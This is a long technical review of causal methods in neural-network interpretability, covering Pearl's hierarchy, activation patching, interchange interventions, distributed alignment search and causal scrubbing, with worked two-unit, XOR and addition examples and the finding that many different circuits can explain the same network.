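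In the two-unit network, V contains only the multiples of (1, 1). If F = h₁, x₁ = (0, 0) and ζ = t(−1, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), then the added term is t(h₂ − h₁). This term is zero whenever the units agree, and adding it to h₁ gives the rule (1 − t)h₁ + t·h₂. Setting h₁ to 0 on x = 1 adds (−1, 0) to the activations, which lowers the output of the original F from 1 to 0. The added term raises the output by (−1, 0) · t(−1, 1) = t, so the edited output is t. If x is 1 half the time, the average edit is (−½, 0), which is not a multiple of (1, 1), so the proposition applies.

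It requires the rest of the network to run as usual after the edit. The outcome that probes learn to predict must be F(H) itself, apart from rescaling and random noise that averages to zero. F must have slopes that change continuously, neither F nor its slopes may grow faster than a polynomial, and the slopes and the edit must have finite mean squares. These conditions are mild, and Guo and colleagues say the smoothness conditions hold for the four language models they study.

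The argument depends more heavily on which functions the analyst considers possible. Adding a weighted sum of the activations and a constant to any possible F must give another possible F. An analyst who knows enough about F to rule out some of the resulting functions can avoid the conclusion, as the assumption about negative weights showed. Guo and colleagues point out that limiting how fast the slopes change does not help, because the added term has the same slope everywhere. Limiting how large the slopes can be would restrict t.

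The proposition also does not apply when ordinary activations vary in every direction, because V then contains every possible edit. But recordings of n prompts can show at most n − 1 directions, while a layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of units. In the groups of at most eleven prompts that Guo and colleagues used, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the recorded directions, though they add that the full range of ordinary prompts may cover far more. The proposition limits only what can be learned from recordings, and an analyst who has the network itself can compute α from its gradients.

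### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim and three co-authors (2021), presents a broader theorem that covers causal models of every kind. It concerns when the answers to one of Pearl's three kinds of question determine the answers to the next. Intervention *collapses* to association for a model if every other model with the same variables and the same observational probabilities also agrees with it about every intervention. The collapse of counterfactuals to intervention is defined in the same way. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse. If someone drew a structural causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be 0. Intervention never collapses to association, a result that *A Topological Perspective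 on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) also states.

One of their examples has a treatment X and a recovery Y that depend on two unseen fair coins, U₁ and U₂. In one model, X = U₁ and Y = U₂, so the treatment does nothing. In the other, patients get the treatment when the coins match, and they recover if U₁ is 1, or if U₂ is 1 and they are treated. Each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both models. But if a doctor treats everyone, half of the patients recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

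The extra clause for recovery applies only to treated patients whose coins differ. Unless the doctor intervenes, only patients with matching coins get the treatment, so the clause, like the term t(h₂ − h₁), takes effect only under an intervention.

The hierarchy theorem doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because its rival models include some that no analyst of a network would consider. In one step of the proof, Bareinboim and co-authors replace the original model with one in which a single hidden cause drives all the variables and none of them affects another. Someone who knows the wiring diagram and records the inputs can reject that model at once. The two-unit example is a stronger objection to relying on recordings, since all its rival networks have the same wiring, no hidden causes and no randomness. But the theorem still applies to cases that Proposition 1 doesn't cover,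 if the analyst can't exclude hidden causes.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to simplified models, showing that a simplified model can match a detailed one on everything observable and still be wrong about interventions. This matters because most explanations of a network are much shorter than the network.

More observational data doesn't help, and Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, calculate how large the remaining error must be. Suppose two candidate models fit all the observations but disagree about a share d of the permitted interventions. A method that only observes must give the same answers whichever candidate is true, and where the candidates disagree, those answers can't match both. In the worst case it therefore gets at least d/2 of the interventions wrong, on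 average, however many observations it has. The network that outputs h₁ and the one that outputs h₂ disagree about two edits on x = 1, setting h₁ to 0 and setting h₂ to 0. If only those edits are permitted, d is 1, and no observational method is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

They also trained image classifiers on pictures of three handwritten digits in which ink colour correlated with the size of the number. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the labels based on shape in 26% of cases. Labels based on colour differ from those based on shape equally often, so the networks might have been reading the colour. The held-out test had not revealed this possibility.

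### Ruling out circuits one edit at a time

The analyst can settle such cases by running edits on which the remaining candidate models disagree and dropping the candidates that predicted the wrong result. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the true model is among the candidates, then once no permitted edit separates those that remain, they all agree with the true model on every permitted edit. The analyst can check whether any permitted edit still separates them without knowing which model is true. In the experiment with coloured digits, this elimination took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

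The two-pathway network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the same process for circuits. In this network, units A and B each copy the input bit X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate circuit's prediction comes from setting every unit outside the circuit to 0, so editing one of those outside units doesn't change the prediction.

| Test | Network | Neither unit | A alone | B alone | A and B |
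|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three circuits fit the two unedited rows equally well: A alone, B alone, and the pair. Preferring small circuits would wrongly rule out the pair, which is the only circuit that predicts every row. Any further preference between A alone and B alone would be arbitrary, because the two units are interchangeable.

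Every edit in the table rules out one of the single-unit circuits. Two edits to the same unit are enough to rule out both and leave only the pair. Setting A to 1 on X = 0 rules out B alone, and setting A to 0 on X = 1 rules out A alone.

The last two rows are easy to misread. Ablating A or B alone doesn't change the network's output, but ablating both changes it to 0. An analyst who takes "no change" to mean "not involved" would wrongly conclude that neither unit contributes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this kind of test systematically misses causes when several similar ones operate at once. The edits identify the circuit only because the analyst compares their results with the results expected from each candidate circuit as a whole.

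*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that adding questions never enlarges the equivalence class, because a candidate explanation that answers a longer list of questions correctly also answers every shorter list within it correctly. For the same reason, an analyst can't make an explanation unique by removing questions.

The rule requires a candidate that fits exactly. If we remove the pair from the list and test the remaining circuits on the unedited runs and the runs with A set to 1, A alone is always right and wins. If we then add the runs with B set to 1, A alone is sometimes wrong on them, while B alone is always right. When both edits carry the same weight, the two circuits have the same average error, so the added runs leave them tied.

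This condition can fail without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested their method on networks that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on. Certificates covering edits to that unit could then be void without any sign of it, although twenty more edits chosen at random exposed 69% of the void certificates. Knowing which edits to run is also harder in a large network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the open problem, because a spare pathway may be active only in some contexts.

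### Where a hidden common cause can sit

Joshi and colleagues warn that an earlier layer may cause both the activations a probe reads and the refusal it predicts. How far this warning applies depends on whether the analyst recorded all of a layer or only part of it.

Bareinboim and co-authors describe the medical version of the problem. Patients with a natural resistance to a disease are likely to survive, and they are also likely to show a symptom that makes doctors prescribe a certain drug. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others, so the drug looks helpful. But only 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

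Recordings of part of a layer can mislead in the same way. In the network that outputs h₂, the value of h₁ predicts the output perfectly because x causes both, yet setting h₁ to 0 does not change the output. Someone who recorded only h₁ would not see that the input reaches the output through h₂.

A complete layer leaves no such route. If everything that affects the output has to pass through the layer, then y = g(h), where h lists all the layer's activations and g is a fixed function. For any state h* in the support, it follows that

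p(y | h = h*) = p(y | do(h = h*))

A network gives the same output whether its layer reaches this state on an ordinary run or we put it there. All three two-unit networks output 0 on ordinary runs in which both units are 0, and they also output 0 when we set both units to 0 on x = 1.

This argument requires recording a complete layer, which few studies do. In a language model, a complete layer includes the activations at every token, because the computation for one token uses activations from others. Guo and colleagues define H this way, apart from the first position, which they hold constant, but their main probes read only the last position. Language models also usually carry a running total of activations past each component, so the output of one component is never the whole layer. A single direction that a probe picks out isn't a complete layer either. Joshi and colleagues' warning therefore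 applies to most claims about refusal or sentiment, even though it does not hold for a complete layer.

### New information comes from outside the support

The equation y = g(h) also limits what an analyst can learn from an edit. If an edit puts the complete layer in a state that some ordinary input also produces, the output is the same, so a recording of that input already contains the result. An analyst with complete recordings therefore learns something new only from edits that create states no ordinary input produces.

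In the network that detects whether exactly one input is on, we therefore learn nothing from setting h₃ to 0 on the input (1, 0) that we couldn't learn by recording the network on (0, 1). Setting h₂ to 0 on (1, 1) does give us information that recordings don't.

The edits that separated the rival explanations all produced combinations of values that never occur in ordinary runs. Setting h₁ to 0 on x = 1 gives the state (0, 1), while ordinary runs give only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting A to 1 on X = 0 gives A = 1 and B = 0, which never occur together in ordinary runs. The value A = 1 is normal on its own, and activation patching would copy it from any run with X = 1.

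This limit is looser in practice because nobody has recordings of every ordinary input. An edit can save the work of finding an input that produces a given state. An analyst who records only part of a layer can also learn from edits that stay inside the support, just as a drug trial is informative even though it puts patients only in conditions that also occur outside the trial. Suppose h₁ and h₂ did sometimes vary separately, and the analyst had recorded only h₁ and the output. Setting h₁ to 0 would show whether the output depends on h₁, which the correlation between h₁ and the output could not.

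Recordings don't show how a network behaves in states that its normal inputs never produce. Edits can create those states, but the network's behavior in them may misrepresent how it normally works.

The difference between the three two-unit networks matters even though they behave identically in ordinary use, partly because h₁ and h₂ may not stay equal. If an engineer removes h₁ to save computation, the network that outputs h₁ stops working, while the one that outputs h₂ is unaffected. Further training that changes how h₁ responds to x would have a similar effect. "The network uses h₁" is a claim about the function g, and it has consequences for any change to the network, planned or not.

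### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual

Researchers also disagree about whether interventions can support counterfactual claims. Joshi and colleagues describe claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". But a network is a program, so anyone with access can rerun it on the same prompt with an edit in place.

The pessimistic view comes from fields where nobody can rerun a case. Bareinboim and co-authors imagine a patient who took a treatment and died. A hidden fair coin decides who survives. In one model, patients survive if the coin shows 1, treated or not. In the other, treated patients survive on 1 and untreated patients on 0. Both models predict that half of each group will survive, so no trial can distinguish them. Because nobody can rerun this patient's case without the treatment, nobody can tell whether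 the patient would have died anyway, as the first model implies, or lived, as the second implies.

The standard way to calculate a counterfactual starts by inferring the hidden conditions from what happened. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes that this requires knowing how those conditions produced the outcome, which is why counterfactuals normally need extra assumptions. Ibeling and Icard prove that no experiment could confirm any assumption strong enough to yield all counterfactuals from experiments.

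They also prove that the causal hierarchy has exceptions at this level. In a fully deterministic model, the results of interventions determine every counterfactual. A network with one particular input is such a model. This follows from how the program works, so an analyst doesn't have to confirm it by experiment.

An experiment on a network can show effects on individual cases that the averages in a medical trial would hide. Suppose a language model that always picks its top-scoring word refuses 50 out of 100 prompts both before and after an edit. The edit may have changed none of the decisions, or it may have reversed all 100. The refusal rate is the same either way, but the analyst can find out which happened by comparing the runs prompt by prompt. A trial with two groups of patients would yield only the two rates. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured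 Causal Inputs* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating interventions as questions about a population and counterfactuals as questions about an individual.

Joshi and colleagues concede part of this. They list "when does activation patching coincide with counterfactual conditioning" among the open questions for research, and they say that a claim of necessity needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. For a network's own activations, the program that computes them is that model. Most of the dispute can be resolved if each side states which variables it means.

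| The claim is about | What has to stay fixed | Whether an analyst can keep it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| An activation, or the scores for the next word | The input | Yes, by rerunning the input |
| A text that the model wrote | The input and the random draws | Yes, with the sampling program and its saved random numbers; otherwise only by assuming a rule for the draws |
| A concept, such as harmfulness | Everything else about the request | Only after specifying which activations stand for the concept |

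Joshi and colleagues have the better case on the last row. Suppose an analyst removes a direction associated with harmfulness, and the model answers a request it had refused. The rerun proves that the model would have answered with those activations, but not that it would have answered if it had classified the request as harmless. The direction may carry other concepts too, and the program doesn't define which activations a harmless version of the same request would have produced. Two analysts who define the concept differently can each do a correct rerun and reach opposite conclusions. An analyst can instead change the input and let the unedited network compute the rest, as Bleher does, but must then find a request that differs only in harmfulness.

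Correct counterfactuals about single activations do not always combine into an explanation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that they are not transitive. One variable can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. This happens in the network that detects whether exactly one input is on, which computes y = h₁ − 2h₂. Switching both inputs on changes h₂ from 0 to 1. Making that change to h₂ alone, with both inputs off, changes the output from 0 to −2. But switching both inputs on leaves the output at 0, because h₁ also rises by 2 and cancels the effect.

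## Testing whether a network runs a given algorithm

If correct findings about single activations don't always add up to an explanation, researchers can instead start with a complete algorithm that the network might be running. They work out what the algorithm would output after an edit, then make the matching edit in the network and check whether its output is the same. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others, mostly at Stanford, have built a research programme on this idea. An ablation can show that part of a network matters, but they also want to know what information that part holds and how the rest of the network uses it.

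### Adding three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. The network could do this in several ways. They hypothesize that it first computes S = x + y, keeps z separately, and then adds S and z. Suppose they suspect that a group of hidden units, L, holds S.

Researchers first make the edit in the algorithm, which computes S, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6, and on (4, 5, 6) it computes S = 9. Replacing S with 9 in the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers then make the same edit in the network. They record the activations of L, the part of the network they are testing, on (4, 5, 6), copy them into L during the run on (1, 2, 3), and read the output. If L has the same role as S, the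 network outputs 12 instead of either input's normal sum, 6 or 15.

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The run being edited is the base, and the run that supplies the activations is the source. The operation is the same as activation patching, except that the algorithm being tested gives an exact prediction of the result.

One correct prediction is weak evidence. In this example, each source digit is 3 larger than the base digit it replaces, so the output would be 12 whichever two digits L carried. A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method instead uses the base (1, 3, 5), which gives a different output for each pair of digits. The table shows the output after a swap from (4, 5, 6), depending on what L holds.

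| L holds | Base (1, 2, 3) | Base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the network's output matches the algorithm's on every pair, and the same kind of test succeeds for the units that supposedly hold z, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

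A probe might also find x + y in L, but it could do so even if the network never used the sum. Attribution methods do measure something causal, which is how much each part contributes to the output. But they give L a single score, and we can't tell from it what L combines or what the network later combines it with.

The swap can leave the network in a state that an ordinary input would also produce. If L holds only x + y and the rest of the layer holds only z, copying L from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) produces the same state as running the network on (4, 5, 3). If L also carries information about z, the swapped state combines information about z = 6 with information about z = 3, and the output may be wrong. The test therefore checks whether the network keeps x + y separate from z.

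### Causal abstraction and interchange-intervention accuracy

In the 2025 journal version of their theory, Geiger and colleagues define causal abstraction for networks and algorithms in general. The definition starts from an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of activations. The groups can't overlap, and some activations may belong to none.

The alignment also needs a translation, τ, from activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. For swaps, the analyst can build τ from ordinary runs. L's state on the input (4, 5, 6) translates to S = 9, because the algorithm computes S = 9 on that input. If L were in the same state on an input with a different S, the translation would be inconsistent and the alignment would fail. States that L never enters on any input have no translation.

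Write N(i) for the network's state after an edit i, and A(ω(i)) for the algorithm's state after the matching edit ω(i). The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under that alignment, when

τ(N(i)) = A(ω(i))

for every edit i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In other words, editing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching edit in the algorithm. The network can be far more complicated than the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values that make no difference.

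Large trained networks rarely satisfy this equation exactly, so researchers usually report a score, interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps tested)

A swap between two runs on the same input changes nothing, so IIA measured only on such swaps is just how often the network and the algorithm agree. Swaps between different inputs are a harder test. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can perform a task perfectly and still have an imperfect IIA, which means it found a solution other than the proposed algorithm, at least under that alignment.

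### When no single unit holds the variable

The toy network from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that outputs −1.2 on the input (0, 1) shows what can go wrong with the choice of units. It should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1. Its hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

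The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive number counts as "true". The network gets all four inputs right.

Another algorithm to test keeps x₁ and x₂ as separate variables and then checks whether both are 1. One hypothesis is that h₁ stands for x₁. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing x₁ with 1 changes the algorithm's answer to "true". In the network, the swap raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, and the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as "false", so the algorithm's prediction is wrong.

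This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so h₁ has an IIA of about 94%. This score is less impressive given that a network that always answered "false" would reach 75%.

Rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, which counts as "true". All 16 swaps succeed. The network does keep the two variables separate, but each is spread over both units.

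Here we could read the right rotation off the weights. Distributed alignment search, the method that the paper introduces, learns it:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions that each of the algorithm's variables may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply a rotation R to both lists of activations.
3. Replace the chosen dimensions of the rotated base with those of the source, undo the rotation, and let the rest of the network run.
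4. Make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer, leaving the network and the algorithm unchanged.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA with the finished rotation.

With one source, the swap in steps 2 and 3 is

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. P₁ keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the others to zero, while P₀ does the opposite. To swap several variables at once, the analyst gives each its own source and its own set of dimensions.

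The training labels are the algorithm's outputs after the swap, such as 12 for the network that adds, whereas a probe is trained on labels that describe the original input.

Researchers still have to find the layer and the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, removes part of this search by learning how many dimensions to swap. It uses a mask that gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of the method, in which any invertible function can replace the rotation.

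### Results on equality and entailment

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* first tries the search on small networks trained to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

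In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the search found dimensions for both checks with an IIA of 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. A brute-force search over groups of whole units reached at most 60%. A rival algorithm stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the last step. It also solves the task perfectly, so ordinary inputs could not have distinguished the two algorithms, but its IIA did not exceed 55% in any layer.

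The same paper also tests a version of the language model BERT that the researchers trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car." Negation reverses the relation, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing another instrument. The proposed algorithm has two true-or-false variables, which represent whether the first of the differing words implies the second and whether the sentences contain a negation.

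In layer 9 of 12 in BERT, the search found 256 of 768 dimensions for each variable, with an IIA of 100%. The nearest alignment made of whole units scored 51%. These figures, like those for the equality networks, are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so accuracy on new pairs could be lower.

The researchers then applied a second rotation to the 256 dimensions that stood for "the first word implies the second". This split them into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. At this point BERT was apparently storing "taxi" and "car" rather than a conclusion about how they are related. The first test succeeded anyway because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. The addition test has the same limitation, since the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would still give 12 if L held x and y separately and the network added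 them later.

In the equality network, the same check did not find the first object's identity, and IIA stayed near 50%. The paper concludes that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". The evidence for this is better than it was for BERT, but it rests partly on not finding the identity, and the search could only have found it if some rotation separates it out.

A flexible search can also find structure that training didn't create. To check for this, the researchers ran the search on networks with random weights, which score 50% on the equality task. The search could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The researchers take this as reassurance that the search can't build new behaviour out of random structure. But because IIA rose in the wide random networks, a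 score from a very wide layer is hard to interpret without the score from a random network of the same size.

Researchers who control a network's training can choose where it represents each of the algorithm's variables instead of searching for them afterward. In interchange-intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab describes, they make this choice and then train the network partly on swapped runs, using the algorithm's outputs as the correct answers. The network learns the task and the intended structure together.

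### Causal scrubbing

If a network runs the proposed algorithm, there should also be many swaps that don't change its output. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests those swaps. For example, the network that adds three numbers outputs 9 on (1, 3, 5). If L holds only x + y, replacing its activations with those from (2, 2, 7) should still give 9, because the first two numbers again add up to 4. Units that supposedly don't affect the output should be replaceable with their activations on any input.

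In an example from Redwood Research, the hypothesis is that one part of a network, A, checks whether the first of three numbers is above 3, and a second part, B, checks the second number. A third part, D, combines their results to compute whether either number is above 3. The third number and another part, C, play no role in the hypothesis. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can therefore take its activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both above 3, and C can take its activation from a randomly chosen run.

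The full procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each part the hypothesis includes, the analyst picks a random input that gives the same value as the original input for the variable that part represents. For the parts the hypothesis leaves out, the analyst picks any random input. The same steps are repeated for whatever feeds into each included part, back to the input layer, so one scrubbed run combines activations from many inputs. The analyst then averages the network's performance over many runs and compares it with normal performance. A smaller drop means that the hypothesis accounts for more of the behaviour.

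Redwood Research prefers replacing activations with ones from random inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this matches the claim under test. A hypothesis that gives C no role usually means that C carries no information about the current input that the behaviour depends on, not that the network would work without C. Using an activation from a random input removes that information but keeps C within its usual range of values.

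Scrubbing is less strict than interchange interventions in one respect. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never edits the algorithm, so it yields no prediction about how an output should change. If somebody wrongly proposed that the network computes x + y and then *subtracts* z, scrubbing would not detect the mistake, because the inputs that agree on x + y and on z are the same as under the correct algorithm. An interchange test would detect it.

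Redwood Research acknowledges that the method tests a weaker claim than the full hypothesis and can't rule out every wrong hypothesis. It tests whether inputs that are equivalent for a variable in the hypothesis are also equivalent for the matching part of the network. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere passes, because it treats no two different inputs as equivalent and so allows no swaps. A good result is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allows many swaps.

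### What a perfect score guarantees

A perfect IIA means that the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output for every input and swap tested. On a small enough problem, the test can cover every possible input and swap. In their journal article, Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand for the equality task with three shapes, which allows 81 inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources for swapping both. They used a program to check that the network and the algorithm always agree, so the algorithm can replace the network for those inputs and swaps without error.

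Nobody can run every swap on a language model, so a perfect score is based on only a sample of them. If 3,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 swaps from the same distribution would fail. But any rare failures might be concentrated on one kind of input.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says a perfect score means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. That is true only if "possible" means the swaps in the definition. Setting L to a value that no input produces isn't one of those swaps, because that value has no translation. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that the network and the algorithm agree on new inputs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that an algorithm can be a valid abstraction over one range of values and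 predict wrongly over a larger one. For example, a network that outputs x and an algorithm that outputs x² agree when x is 0 or 1 but not when x is 2.

Proponents of the test infer more from it than that the algorithm's predictions are correct. In the addition example, Geiger and colleagues conclude from perfect agreement that L encodes x + y and has the same causal role as S. The Stanford AI Lab adds that people can then use the algorithm to answer questions about whether the network is robust, fair and safe to deploy. Robustness questions often concern unfamiliar inputs, which the test may not have covered. Extending the result to those inputs is an ordinary scientific generalisation, and it is more convincing when the algorithm is short and has matched the network across many varied swaps.

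Geiger and colleagues are cautious about steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. They argue that a successful interchange analysis also provides a way to control the network, but that being able to control a network doesn't show how it computes. Steering can work by changing activations that have the same value on every input. Swapping those activations between inputs would do nothing, so the network can't be using them to tell one input from another.

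An algorithm that correctly predicts the result of every tested swap may still not be the one the network runs. A different algorithm might predict the same results, or a swap might succeed through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

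## The case that successful interventions do not single out one mechanism

If a network is small enough, a computer can try every possible explanation of it and count how many pass the tests. Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on logic gates. They found more than one valid explanation in every case.

### Counting the explanations of one XOR network

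One of their networks learned XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The three-unit network whose output is y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0·h₃ computes the same function.

Méloux and colleagues first searched a tiny network for circuits and then asked what the parts of each circuit compute. They found 85 circuits that reproduce XOR without error. Each circuit could be read as an arrangement of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of units that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect mappings, counting only those with no unnecessary units. At least one of the two algorithms must therefore fit the network in 80 or more ways.

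The three-unit network shows where such numbers come from. Since h₃ has no effect on the output, the circuits with and without it are both perfect. The unit h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are on, so it is an AND gate if we read 1 as "true" and a NAND gate if we read 0 as "true". The second reading also changes which gate the output is. Two algorithms also correctly predict the result of every swap, if we count any output above ½ as 1. One checks whether either input is on (h₁) and whether both are (h₂), and answers 1 if either is on but not both. The other works out the answer in a single step, stores it in h₁ and h₂ together, and copies it to the output.

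The number of explanations grew steeply with network size. Networks trained on several gates at once tended to have fewer explanations, though still more than one, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to classify handwritten digits. They could search only part of it exhaustively, and that part contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss than the 85 circuits because they had already passed the swap test. The circuits only had to reproduce the network's outputs, and further edits might rule many of them out, just as forcing single units on or off settled the case of two interchangeable pathways.

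### Merging explanations that differ only in detail

A defender of interventions can reply that many of these explanations are the same. Calling h₂ an AND gate or a NAND gate is a choice of words. The one-step algorithm for XOR is the two-step algorithm with its middle steps merged, so the two are consistent.

Causal abstraction allows one variable in an algorithm to stand for several units in a network, including units that do the same job. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes four numbers and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results agree. The algorithm's variable for "the first two match" corresponds to a pair of hidden units, and it is true when the two units have equal values. Four other hidden units correspond to nothing in the algorithm. *Tracking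 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar idea to compare networks, compressing each complicated circuit into a single chain of steps. It also notes that even when the network and the algorithm are fixed, there can be more than one alignment between them.

Experiments on language models suggest that merging can help. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models questions that take two steps to answer. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never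 had this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every one. The table shows the number of questions for which two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the answer.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, flipped by two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Someone who found one of these subsets might call it "the Simba neurons" without knowing that a completely different set would have done as well. The neurons' effects are nearly additive, and scaling and summing their separate effects accounts for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Several different subsets therefore seem able to change the answer when the model's preference is weak to begin with. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model only weakly preferred the right answer,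 and for 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. The claim that these neurons jointly push the answer towards Simba is less specific than a claim about a particular subset, and more stable. Even that claim may be too specific, because activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer.

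Merging changes the question from which units carry out a step to which steps the network carries out. It doesn't refute the counts, and it gives no way to choose between two algorithms with incompatible intermediate steps. The analyst also has to choose how far to merge, because merging too far leaves a description like "the network turns the inputs into the answer", which fits any network that solves the task and explains nothing.

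### Different circuits with the same function

Researchers can also test whether circuits that look different do different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They built each sequence from words in one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mix of frequencies as a control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all, with an automatic method that removes a connection if replacing its signal barely changes the output.

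The models appear to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, although an analyst could easily have concluded otherwise because the circuits differed between frequency bands and were larger for rare words. Connections found in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from different bands were also interchangeable in swap tests. Even repeated extractions within one band gave different circuits, so Makou and colleagues conclude that the method draws from an equivalence class of circuits that do the same thing.

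A test that finds no difference might be insensitive. The study checked this by training small networks to follow one of two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same test detected the difference. The study did not check whether the test can detect differences between word positions or between features inside a component, so it could still miss them.

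A circuit should also be tested with only the connections that the extraction method kept. Some tests instead keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. This has raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points and hidden the fact that different sets of connections could do the same job.

Other circuits may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often claims change from one extracted circuit to another, and it calls the finding of Makou and colleagues the strongest objection to this design. If all the circuits did the same thing, such changes would show only which circuit the method happened to pick. A direct comparison found that the paper's circuits did not all function alike.

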